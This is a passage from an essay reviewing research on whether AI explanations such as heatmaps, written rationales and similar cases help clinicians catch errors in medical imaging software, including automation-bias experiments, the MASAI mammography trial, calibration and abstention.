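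Another approach is to remove the highlighted areas from all the training images and train the network again. If its accuracy falls, those areas contained useful information. This avoids the unfamiliar grey square, but it tests a new network rather than the one in the product. Krishna and colleagues add that people who use explanations often have no access to the underlying model, so they can't retrain it.

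Such measures don't consistently rank the same method best. Tomsett and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that small differences in how researchers calculate a measure can change its results considerably, and that rankings of heatmap methods based on these measures can be untrustworthy. A manufacturer that tried several measures could therefore report the one on which its heatmap scored best.

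Defenders of explanation methods reasonably reply that Grad-CAM has passed the weight test on both photographs and X-rays, so it is at least connected to what the network learned. Researchers can also plant a feature so that they know what the network relied on. For example, they might add a small marker to every pneumonia image in the training set, train a network, and confirm that it gives 95% with the marker and 6% without it on the same film. They can then check whether the heatmap highlights the marker. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used two-object pictures in a similar way, and the methods it tested did well.

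Planted features are probably the best test available, since they check whether an explanation shows what the network relied on, rather than whether it looks plausible. But researchers know the right answer only for the network with the planted marker. A heatmap method that finds a bright marker in one corner may still fail on the network a hospital buys, which might combine faint textures from both lungs with traces of the scanner. The results of Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues suggest this worry is justified, because the methods they tested struggled most when the planted signal was hard to see.

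## Do explanations help clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

A faithful explanation helps a radiologist only if they notice what it reveals and act on it. Researchers test whether clinicians do this by giving them AI advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they reject the wrong advice.

### How readily clinicians follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image had a suggested rating beside it, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

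| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the ratings wrong.

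The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out that nobody in this experiment read mammograms without the AI. Some of the 12 cases the AI got wrong may have been difficult anyway, so the size of the drop doesn't show how many errors its suggestions caused. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40. It isn't clear which way this biases the result, because radiologists might be even less suspicious of a product that is nearly always right.

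In a small study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once without AI and once with a commercial program that marks suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst). Ten of the scans had at least one false mark, most often over a harmless loop in a blood vessel.

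The three least experienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked places in 19 of 30 readings without the program, but in 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with the program, up from 9 without it. The three board-certified general radiologists were certain in 18 readings without the program and 14 with it, a difference that could be chance. The three specialists in brain imaging were certain in 19 of 30 readings with or without the program.

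The same program also helped the least experienced group most. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the program. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so a clinician may act on a wrong output without believing it.

AI can also mislead people by failing to flag an abnormality. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Explanations are unlikely to help much with these errors, because the software usually has nothing to highlight when it doesn't detect an abnormality.

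In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests several remedies for automation bias, including teaching users about the system's reasoning. Showing an explanation with every output seems an obvious way to do that.

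### Persuasion and discrimination

Suppose the pneumonia software is right for 90 patients and wrong for 10. Without a heatmap, the radiologist accepts 80 of the right outputs and 6 of the wrong ones. If the heatmap is merely persuasive, the radiologist might accept 88 right outputs and 9 wrong ones, catching only one error instead of four. A heatmap that supports oversight would have to lead the radiologist to accept fewer wrong outputs without accepting fewer right ones.

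An experiment can distinguish the two effects only if some of the AI's outputs are wrong and some clinicians see the same outputs without the explanation. Many experiments lack one of these conditions.

### Marked regions and similar cases

In one of the larger experiments, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from an invented AI assistant. They looked at each X-ray before seeing the advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice. The others saw the patient's X-ray next to a typical example of the suggested diagnosis.

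The bottom row of the table shows the results for a hypothetical AI that is right 90% of the time. For marked regions, the calculation is 0.9 × 92.8 + 0.1 × 23.6 = 85.9.

| Physicians' accuracy | Marked regions | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Overall, for an AI that is right 90% of the time | 85.9% | 79.4% |

Among 1,000 patients, physicians would correctly diagnose 859 with marked regions and 794 with similar cases. The AI would be wrong about 100 of these patients, and physicians would correctly diagnose only about 24 of those 100 with marked regions and 26 with similar cases. A hospital that compared overall accuracy would sensibly choose marked regions, and would gain 65 correct diagnoses without catching any more of the AI's errors. Marked regions would give higher overall accuracy than similar cases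 for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time.

The difference between 23.6% and 26.1% is too small to show which type of explanation is better for catching errors. Only 429 of the 1,735 diagnoses involved wrong advice, so the margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points either way. But both groups clearly did badly. For one patient with a collapsed left lung, 144 of 155 physicians got the diagnosis right when the assistant suggested it, but only 11 of 58 did when it suggested pneumonia in the left lower lobe.

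Physicians who saw marked regions spent less time on the advice, about 19 seconds compared with 23. They also aligned with it faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. It would explain why marked regions helped when the advice was right. It also suggests a risk when the advice is wrong, but the experiment was too small to confirm this.

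Since every physician saw some kind of explanation, the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none. Radiologists made the explanations by hand, so the boxes were probably more sensible than the heatmaps real software produces. Three quarters of the participants were still residents, so the results could be different for senior radiologists.

### Heatmaps

If the pneumonia software relies on the metal token in the corner of the X-ray, a red patch over the token should reveal that. Jabbour and colleagues tested something similar in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, using a description of each patient and a chest X-ray. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged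 80 or over. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease.

| AI advice | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 |
| Normal model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

With the biased models, heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians had lost. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight harm to a gain of about 7 points. This is discouraging because these heatmaps should have made the bias unusually easy to notice. However, the participants were not radiologists, who would probably be quicker to notice a highlighted region that made no sense.

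Heatmaps also added little in an experiment with specialists. A review of 51 studies by Ud Din and colleagues describes how 35 neurosurgeons assessed 25 brain MRI scans of tumours, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap as well. The last increase is about 7 more correct answers out of 875, which could easily be chance. The heatmap always came last, so even this gain might come from having another look at the scan. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of the heatmap, 31% got worse.

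The heatmaps in that experiment came from SmoothGrad, which gave very inconsistent maps when Arun and colleagues compared networks trained on chest X-rays. A better method might have helped more, but poor heatmaps can't fully account for the result. A mammography experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions used idealised explanations designed by hand. Ud Din and colleagues report that neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions.

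*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) examined confidence as well as accuracy. Thirty-one medical geneticists tried to identify genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of children's faces, before and after seeing an AI prediction. Thirteen of them also saw a heatmap and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had influenced the prediction.

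When the AI was wrong, the geneticists' accuracy fell by 20.5 points with these explanations and 21.3 points without them. Their confidence fell by 0.15 with the explanations and 0.06 without, on a scale from −2 to +2. The explanations may have made the geneticists a little more doubtful, but not enough to make them keep their original answer. A small loss of confidence could still matter in a hospital, where a doubtful doctor can ask a colleague or order a test, which the geneticists couldn't do in the experiment.

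A heatmap may even make clinicians less accurate when they see it before the AI's verdict. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed limb X-rays to 94 radiographers and student radiographers. On X-rays with a fracture or other abnormality, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after participants saw the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the AI's verdict. Perhaps the heatmap drew attention away from the abnormality, or its colours were hard to interpret without a verdict. The AI was right for only 12 of the 21 examinations, and each participant saw only three examinations, many of them on a phone. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the risk of a bad heatmap than about heatmaps in general.

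More detail doesn't necessarily help either. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed AI explanations, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour's location with further detail. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the AI's output alone, and found them harder to understand.

In real hospitals, clinicians may ignore both the heatmap and the AI's advice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an emergency department gave 45 physicians AI readings of chest X-rays with Grad-CAM heatmaps. According to a review by Ud Din and colleagues, the AI was accurate but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. The review also includes a tool for grading narrowed neck arteries that improved diagnosis across three centres, so the task and the setting matter.

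Heatmaps do little for oversight, perhaps partly because clinicians don't consult them when they most need to. In an eye-tracking study cited by Ud Din and colleagues, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Another reason is that a heatmap shows only a location. If the software mistakes an old scar for pneumonia, the heatmap will highlight a real shadow but won't show that it is harmless.

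### Written explanations

Written explanations can describe the findings the software supposedly detected, which gives clinicians more to check but can also make the software's output more convincing even when it is wrong.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps. Each of 85 doctors and medical students read 80 chest X-rays. They saw 20 with the AI's finding alone, 20 with the finding and a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with the finding and a written explanation, and 20 with all three. The participants had some training in reading chest X-rays but were mostly not radiologists. They thought they were using four different AI systems, but the same network produced all the findings, 70% of which were right.

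Across all the X-rays, accuracy was about the same with all four kinds of support. But when the AI was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 6.2 points lower than with heatmaps and 7.3 points lower than with text and heatmaps together. Text seems to have made people more likely to agree with the AI in general, since it also improved their accuracy when the AI was right but its explanation was poor.

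Three radiologists had graded how clinically correct each explanation was. This is separate from whether the finding itself is right. For instance, a text could accurately describe the coughing patient's shadow and then wrongly attribute it to pneumonia. The grades turned out to matter a great deal:

- When the finding was right and the explanation good, or the finding wrong and the explanation poor, text and heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation.
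- When the two did not match, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.
- When the finding was wrong but the text was clinically sound, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than they were without any explanation.

So explanations can help people catch errors if the explanation looks bad when the output is wrong. Clinicians can't tell in advance which cases these are, so the benefit depends on how often this happens with a given product. The researchers chose X-rays to give a fairly even mix of good and poor explanations, and a product with a different mix could do better or worse. Manufacturers that improve the medical quality of their explanations without making the diagnoses more accurate may make the remaining errors more convincing.

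The best evidence in favour of written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues. They recruited 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 difficult cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The other three had advice from GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have long since surpassed. One of these groups saw a brief answer, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, and the third saw a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis.

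Step-by-step explanations clearly worked best. Radiologists who had them were more accurate than those without AI (by 12.2 percentage points), those with the list (9.7 points) and those with the brief answer (7.2 points). The effects are large, and the researchers assigned the groups at random. The participants were practising radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years of medical experience.

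Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model only partly support this. The ranges in the table cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations.

| Format | Followed the model when it was right | Followed the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
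| Brief answer | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted far fewer errors with step-by-step explanations than with the list. Compared with the brief answer, the explanations made no clear difference to errors, but they did make radiologists somewhat more willing to accept correct diagnoses. That is useful, because rejecting good advice also harms patients, but it is not the same as catching mistakes, which human oversight requires.

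The model was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 for the brief answer and 13 for the first diagnosis on the list. Better advice could therefore account for several of the 7.2 points. Step-by-step explanations still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice and the explanation were correct. Among cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, though the researchers note that this comparison excludes the cases where AI support mattered most.

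The list of five diagnoses did worse than one might expect, given that doctors routinely consider alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses. But the model got different cases wrong in each format, and some of its extra errors with the list may have been ones that radiologists would have made anyway.

The two experiments on text are less contradictory than they seem. Kayser and colleagues found more over-reliance with short statements modelled on radiology reports, mainly among people who were not radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists nearly 200 words of reasoning to check against the case. Longer reasoning plausibly helps experts who have time to read it and misleads people who don't, but nobody has tested both kinds of text on both groups.

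### Examples and medical concepts

Ud Din and colleagues find the most consistently positive results for explanations based on examples, such as similar patients or counterfactual images. They suggest that comparing cases makes clinicians think, which looking at a heatmap does not require.

There is only thin evidence that explanations help clinicians catch the AI's mistakes, though the idea is reasonable. In the strongest study, 118 participants understood counterfactual images better than LIME and another heatmap method, and trusted them more. The participants were not medical experts, so the result is little help in judging whether a radiologist would reject a wrong diagnosis. In a study with 16 readers, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar cases. In another with 10 readers, an interface that presented the evidence for and against a diagnosis improved their accuracy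 and their judgement of when to trust the AI.

That last interface also replaced a single verdict with two opposing arguments, which forced readers to decide for themselves and may explain the improvement. But six readers in another study became more confident when they saw typical examples and scores for medical features, whether the AI was right or wrong. In the experiment with 220 physicians, which is not among the 51 studies, those who saw a similar case still accepted most of the wrong advice. Showing a typical example of the suggested disease encourages the physician to look for resemblances. An example of the most likely alternative might work better.

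Concept-based explanations have also had some good results. In a study of pregnancy ultrasound scans, 46 clinicians at six hospitals found explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in about three quarters of cases. For prostate MRI, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly and did not detect tumours any better with them, while seven radiologists in a separate study scored tumours more accurately with an interactive concept-based explanation. The two prostate studies also differed in ways other than the type of explanation. The comparison is worth repeating with more radiologists and with deliberate errors in the AI's output, because clinicians can find a concept-based explanation useful and still accept the wrong diagnosis it accompanies.

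### Liking an explanation and deciding better

Many more of the 51 studies measured what clinicians thought of the explanations than whether the explanations made their decisions safer. The table counts the studies that explicitly measured each outcome.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 |
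| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Usefulness for clinical work | 22 | 20 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety, including resistance to wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

Some of the 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions measure the benefit of the AI rather than the explanation. The review counts the neurosurgeon experiment as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that gain came from the AI's prediction.

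Safety results were much more mixed. Two studies were positive, two were negative, one was mixed and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions even in cases the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

Most of the studies were small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Four of those eight are the experiments with neurosurgeons, geneticists, breast cancer clinicians and emergency physicians, and none of them found that adding an explanation clearly improved diagnosis. The other four mostly measured opinions or understanding. Small studies are also more likely to be published if their results are positive, which is another reason to give the larger experiments more weight.

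Opinions turn out to be a poor guide to performance:

- Participants in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues liked text alone best on average, although it made them most likely to accept errors. They ranked heatmaps last, below no explanation at all, and thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text.
- Radiologists in the language-model experiment found the three formats about equally helpful, despite large differences in how well they performed.
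- The 220 physicians did not rate marked regions as significantly more useful than similar cases, even though marked regions made them faster and more accurate when the AI was right.
- In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, their own assessment of how well they understood six kinds of AI output was often too optimistic.

A manufacturer's survey may accurately report that radiologists find a heatmap clear and useful, but this doesn't show that the heatmap helps them oversee the software better.

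### Real oversight or false reassurance?

The answer depends on the type of explanation and on whether the AI is right.

| Explanation | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Little or no gain over the AI's output alone | No reliable improvement in catching errors |
| Marked regions | Better diagnoses than with a similar case; no comparison with no explanation | Most errors get through |
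| Short text | More agreement, even if the text is poor | More errors accepted than with a heatmap, especially if the text is medically sound |
| Short text with heatmap | Better diagnoses if the explanation is medically sound | Fewer errors accepted than with text alone |
| Step-by-step text from a language model | Better diagnoses, partly because the advice is better | About as many errors accepted as with a brief answer |
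| Similar or contrasting cases | Small gains in small studies | Promising when readers see evidence on both sides, otherwise unclear |
| Medical concepts | Clinicians find them useful | Hardly tested |

"False reassurance" best describes the effect of short written explanations, since people agreed with wrong findings more often when the text sounded right. The experiments on heatmaps mostly suggest that they rarely make clinicians better at catching errors, or much worse. A heatmap can still cause false reassurance indirectly if the hospital or the regulator counts it as a safeguard and leaves out one that works.

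The case that explanations help clinicians oversee AI is strongest when the explanations make them weigh one diagnosis against another, but the evidence comes from a few dozen people. With months of practice on the same product, radiologists might learn to use heatmaps better, or they could equally stop looking at them. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians for long enough to tell.

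If the software is wrong about the patient with the cough, the radiologist's best chance of noticing is still to read the X-ray properly. The red patch is unlikely to reveal the error, and in the experiment with 220 physicians, most accepted the incorrect advice even when they had looked at the X-ray first.

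## Can clinicians oversee a device that gives no explanation?

If explanations seldom help clinicians catch errors, a hospital might do just as well with a device that gives none, provided someone has shown that the device works. Several critics of explainable AI make this argument.

### The case for proven performance

Doctors already use treatments that nobody can fully explain. The philosopher Alex John London made this point in a 2019 essay that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although it is still uncertain why it works. London argued that accuracy should come first, and that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" without firm evidence that patients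 gain something in return.

A convincing explanation can also keep a bad treatment in use. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) apply similar reasoning to AI in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They think current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to get what people want from explanations. Internal validation tests a model on new cases from the same sources as its training data, and external validation tests it on patients from elsewhere.

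In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that a post-hoc explanation can leave users worse informed than no explanation. They call this "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. If a radiologist sees "pneumonia, 83%" and a red patch on the scan, they may think the patch shows the model's reason, whereas with the score alone they would know they hadn't been given one. Babic and colleagues would rather regulators assessed how a device performs when used by its intended users, and required clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices.

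The experiments in the previous section support this for short written explanations, but not clearly for heatmaps. The radiologist would probably lose little if the heatmap were removed from the pneumonia software, but wouldn't get any better at spotting errors.

### What a trial average says about one patient

Suppose a trial finds that the pneumonia software was right for 900 of 1,000 patients (90%). It was right for 760 of the 800 patients who could stand for the X-ray (95%), but for only 140 of the 200 who were too ill to stand and had the X-ray taken in bed (70%). For a patient in intensive care, the relevant figure is 70%, even if the manufacturer advertises 90%.

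The manufacturer could publish separate results for bedside X-rays, but no trial can provide separate results for every combination of age, illness and machine. Even a figure for the patient's own group doesn't show whether this patient is among the 70% or the 30%.

Drug trials have the same limitation. But a doctor who prescribes a blood pressure tablet can measure the patient's blood pressure a few weeks later and change the dose. A wrong "no pneumonia" gives no warning until the patient gets worse. (Some drugs are like this too. Nobody can see whether a statin prevented a particular patient's heart attack.)

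The analogy weakens further when conditions change. A tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, but the images that software analyses vary with the scanner, its settings and the patients. For example, the network that Zech and colleagues trained on images from two hospital systems was less accurate on images from Indiana. Cinà and colleagues give this loss of reliability as one reason AI needs more oversight than other healthcare interventions. They add that clinical trials often have unrepresentative patients and quickly become outdated.

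These are good objections to relying on one trial forever, but they don't show that explanations would solve the problem. A radiologist can't tell from a heatmap that the hospital's new scanner has made the software less accurate. A laboratory analyser may be a better comparison than a drug. Few doctors could say how it measures troponin, but the laboratory regularly tests it on samples with known values to check that it still works.

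### Why explanations might still be needed

Cinà and colleagues think that thorough testing should be the default for every device, and that whether a device also needs to give explanations is a separate question that depends on its job. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may not need to, but software that predicts complications may if doctors are supposed to evaluate the reasons behind the prediction.

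They also think explanations can help before a trial begins, by letting developers discard a model that relies on something clinically absurd. This is useful because trials are slow and expensive, and many fail.

Their argument about individual patients starts from the fact that doctors already weigh conflicting evidence. For example, a CT scan may show what looks like an infected mass while the patient's blood shows no sign of infection. If an explanation shows that a risk model treated certain laboratory results as harmless, a doctor who finds those results worrying has a specific reason to distrust the prediction. Doctors who report such cases can also expose a fault that affects many patients.

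This argument is sound for the ward doctor using the sepsis score, since the score's inputs have clear medical meanings, but only if the explanation accurately reflects how the score was calculated. It is less convincing for an X-ray, where a highlighted region doesn't show which features in that region affected the result.

They also worry that care could become dehumanised if clinicians merely carry out what a proven machine recommends. Evidence of the machine's accuracy would not settle this worry.

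Hatherley and colleagues defend another alternative, inherently interpretable models. They share many of the critics' doubts about post-hoc methods, but argue that an interpretable model could be better for patients even if it is less accurate. One reason is that clinicians may refuse to use a black box, and an accurate device doesn't help patients if it isn't used. People tend to reject an algorithm after seeing it make even small mistakes, especially if they are experts and can't see how it works.

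Their other main reason is that accuracy doesn't automatically improve patients' health, which also depends on how doctors respond to the output. This is true, but it supports testing the doctor and device together at least as much as it supports interpretable models. The worry that doctors will reject the output also applies more in some settings than in others. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists followed the supposed AI too readily.

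### Do interpretable models cost accuracy?

In a well-known case, a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as being at lower risk than other patients. It did so because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Using the network to decide who could safely go home would have put these patients in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate but more transparent model because they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

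Defenders of black boxes reply that the network correctly predicted who died under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different question. That is fair, but somebody has to notice that the questions differ, and a visible weight with the wrong sign makes this much easier.

Rudin argues that people should use a black box for high-stakes decisions only when no interpretable model can match its accuracy. Rudin finds that interpretable models often do as well when the inputs are meaningful, as they are in tables of patient data, and are sometimes more accurate because developers can see what is wrong with the data and fix it. Babic and colleagues, who oppose a duty to explain, accept that complex models may have little advantage on such tables. When fairness is at stake, for example in deciding which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, they favour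 interpretable models even if they are somewhat less accurate.

It is harder to tell whether interpretable models lose accuracy on medical images. Babic and colleagues expect accuracy to fall if regulators restrict developers to models that can be explained well, and *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) also treats this trade-off as real. But Hatherley and colleagues report an argument by Rudin and Radin that several studies have made image-recognition networks interpretable without a significant loss of accuracy. Of the three studies cited in support, one is about general image recognition, one is about sequences, and one is about electrical recordings from the brain, so none of them settles the question for X-rays.

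In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) compares explanation, proven reliability and interpretable design, and considers interpretable design the most promising because a model has to work on new patients and also work well with clinicians. Grote cites an interpretable network that classifies breast masses on mammograms by comparing them with earlier cases.

An interpretable image network is still harder to read than a scoring rule. It may output that a patch of the patient's X-ray resembles a patch from an earlier case of pneumonia, but it judges resemblance by comparing its internal numerical representations of the patches. The radiologist might see a similar shadow where the network has matched scanner texture. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that someone must verify claims of interpretability therefore applies here too.

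So Rudin's rule is reasonable for the sepsis score, and a manufacturer that sells a black box for such a task should be able to say which simpler models it tried. For chest X-rays, it is unknown how much accuracy would be lost by using an interpretable network instead of a black box. To measure the loss, researchers would have to train both kinds of network on the same images and compare them at hospitals that supplied none of those images.

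### What readers saw in the MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is the strongest evidence that AI that doesn't explain its output can work in practice. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the display most fully in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The software, Transpara 1.7.0, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. It could also mark suspicious places on the image, each with a regional score of up to 98.

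| Risk score | Number of radiologists | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The risk score |
| 8–9 | One | The risk score, then any marks and regional scores |
| 10 | Two | The risk score, then any marks and regional scores |
| Highest 1% or so, labelled 10H | Two | The same, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously false |

The risk score was visible from the start, in the worklist and beside the image. The marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the mammogram. When two radiologists read an examination, the second could see the first one's assessment.

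The marks showed radiologists where to look, but nothing on the screen explained how the network had reached its result. Like the box around a suspected tumour, a mark was part of the software's output.

The risk score was also not a probability, so a radiologist who read "10 out of 10" as near certainty of cancer would have been badly wrong. The manufacturer had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score. In earlier studies of the same version, 87–90% of the cancers that screening detected were in examinations that scored 10. If that was also true in MASAI, about 300 of the 3,800 women with this score, or 8%, had a cancer that the radiologists found.

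### What the trial found

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the numbers of cancers and readings in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The latest results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), cover interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

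| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if it produced at most 20% more interval cancers than standard screening. It produced 12% fewer, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its main test, but it did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

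The sensitivity figures follow from the other rows. A rate of 1.55 per 1,000 means about 82 interval cancers, so AI-supported screening detected 338 of about 420 cancers, or 80.5%. It found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. The next round would presumably have caught some of the other 65, and some may never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reassuring. The trial's listed outcomes do not include deaths.

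Radiologists often disagreed with the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in the extra-high-risk group, although they were told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. They set aside about 400 of the software's strongest warnings, although it gave no explanation for them, and the proportion of healthy women recalled was almost the same as without AI.

This shows that experienced radiologists can reject false alarms when they can look at the image themselves. It doesn't show that they can catch a cancer that the software scores low, because the trial compared two complete procedures and did not test responses to wrong outputs. The researchers deliberately showed the score first, hoping to create a "beneficial bias" that would make radiologists less quick to suspect cancer in low-risk examinations and more alert in high-risk ones. The AI Act calls for overseers to remain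 aware of automation bias, whereas this trial deliberately used a similar tendency. Whether this benefits patients depends on how good the scores are at their hospital.

The trial also used one brand of mammography machine, and 16 breast radiologists at a single unit did all the reading. In an interview with Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a radiologist cautioned that US mammograms are not routinely read twice, so American hospitals would start from a different procedure. UCLA Health (2026) notes that computer-aided detection, an older technology without AI, quickly became popular in the early 2000s, and warns that success in experiments does not always carry over to practice.

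Outcomes matter even more when the radiologist has nothing to check. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI selected women who seemed to be at high risk despite negative mammograms. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. A radiologist could hardly have confirmed the AI's risk score by looking at the mammogram again. The comparison shows that MRI helped the women the AI selected, but not how many of them another method would also have selected.

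### Calibrated confidence

Ankolekar imagines a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being malignant. The patient asks for the reason, and the radiologist can't give one. The radiologist could still tell the patient something useful if the software were calibrated, which means that its probabilities match how often nodules turn out to be malignant. Of 100 nodules with a score of 87%, about 87 should be malignant. If only 60 are, the software is overconfident.

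A manufacturer can check this by grouping past cases by score and counting how many patients in each group had the disease. The result may not hold elsewhere. Suppose the pneumonia software is calibrated at a hospital where 10% of the patients who have X-rays have pneumonia, and a clinic where only 1% do starts using it. If the disease looks the same in both places, the odds behind a score of 83% have to be adjusted for the lower starting odds:

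$$\frac{0.83}{0.17}\times\frac{0.01/0.99}{0.10/0.90}\approx 0.44$$

Odds of 0.44 correspond to a probability of 31%. The screen at the clinic would still show 83%.

Calibration helps a radiologist decide how much attention a case needs, but it can't show which 17 of 100 patients with a score of 83% don't have pneumonia. People may also use the number poorly. Hatherley and colleagues quote a warning that people often struggle to reason with probabilities from AI.

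### Abstaining on unfamiliar images

Software can also decline to answer when an image is unlike those it was trained on. Suppose it makes 80 errors on 1,000 X-rays. If it abstains on 100 of them and these include 40 of the errors, its error rate on the remaining 900 falls from 8% to 4.4%, and the radiologist knows to read the other 100 without help. Abstaining on 100 at random would avoid only about 8 errors.

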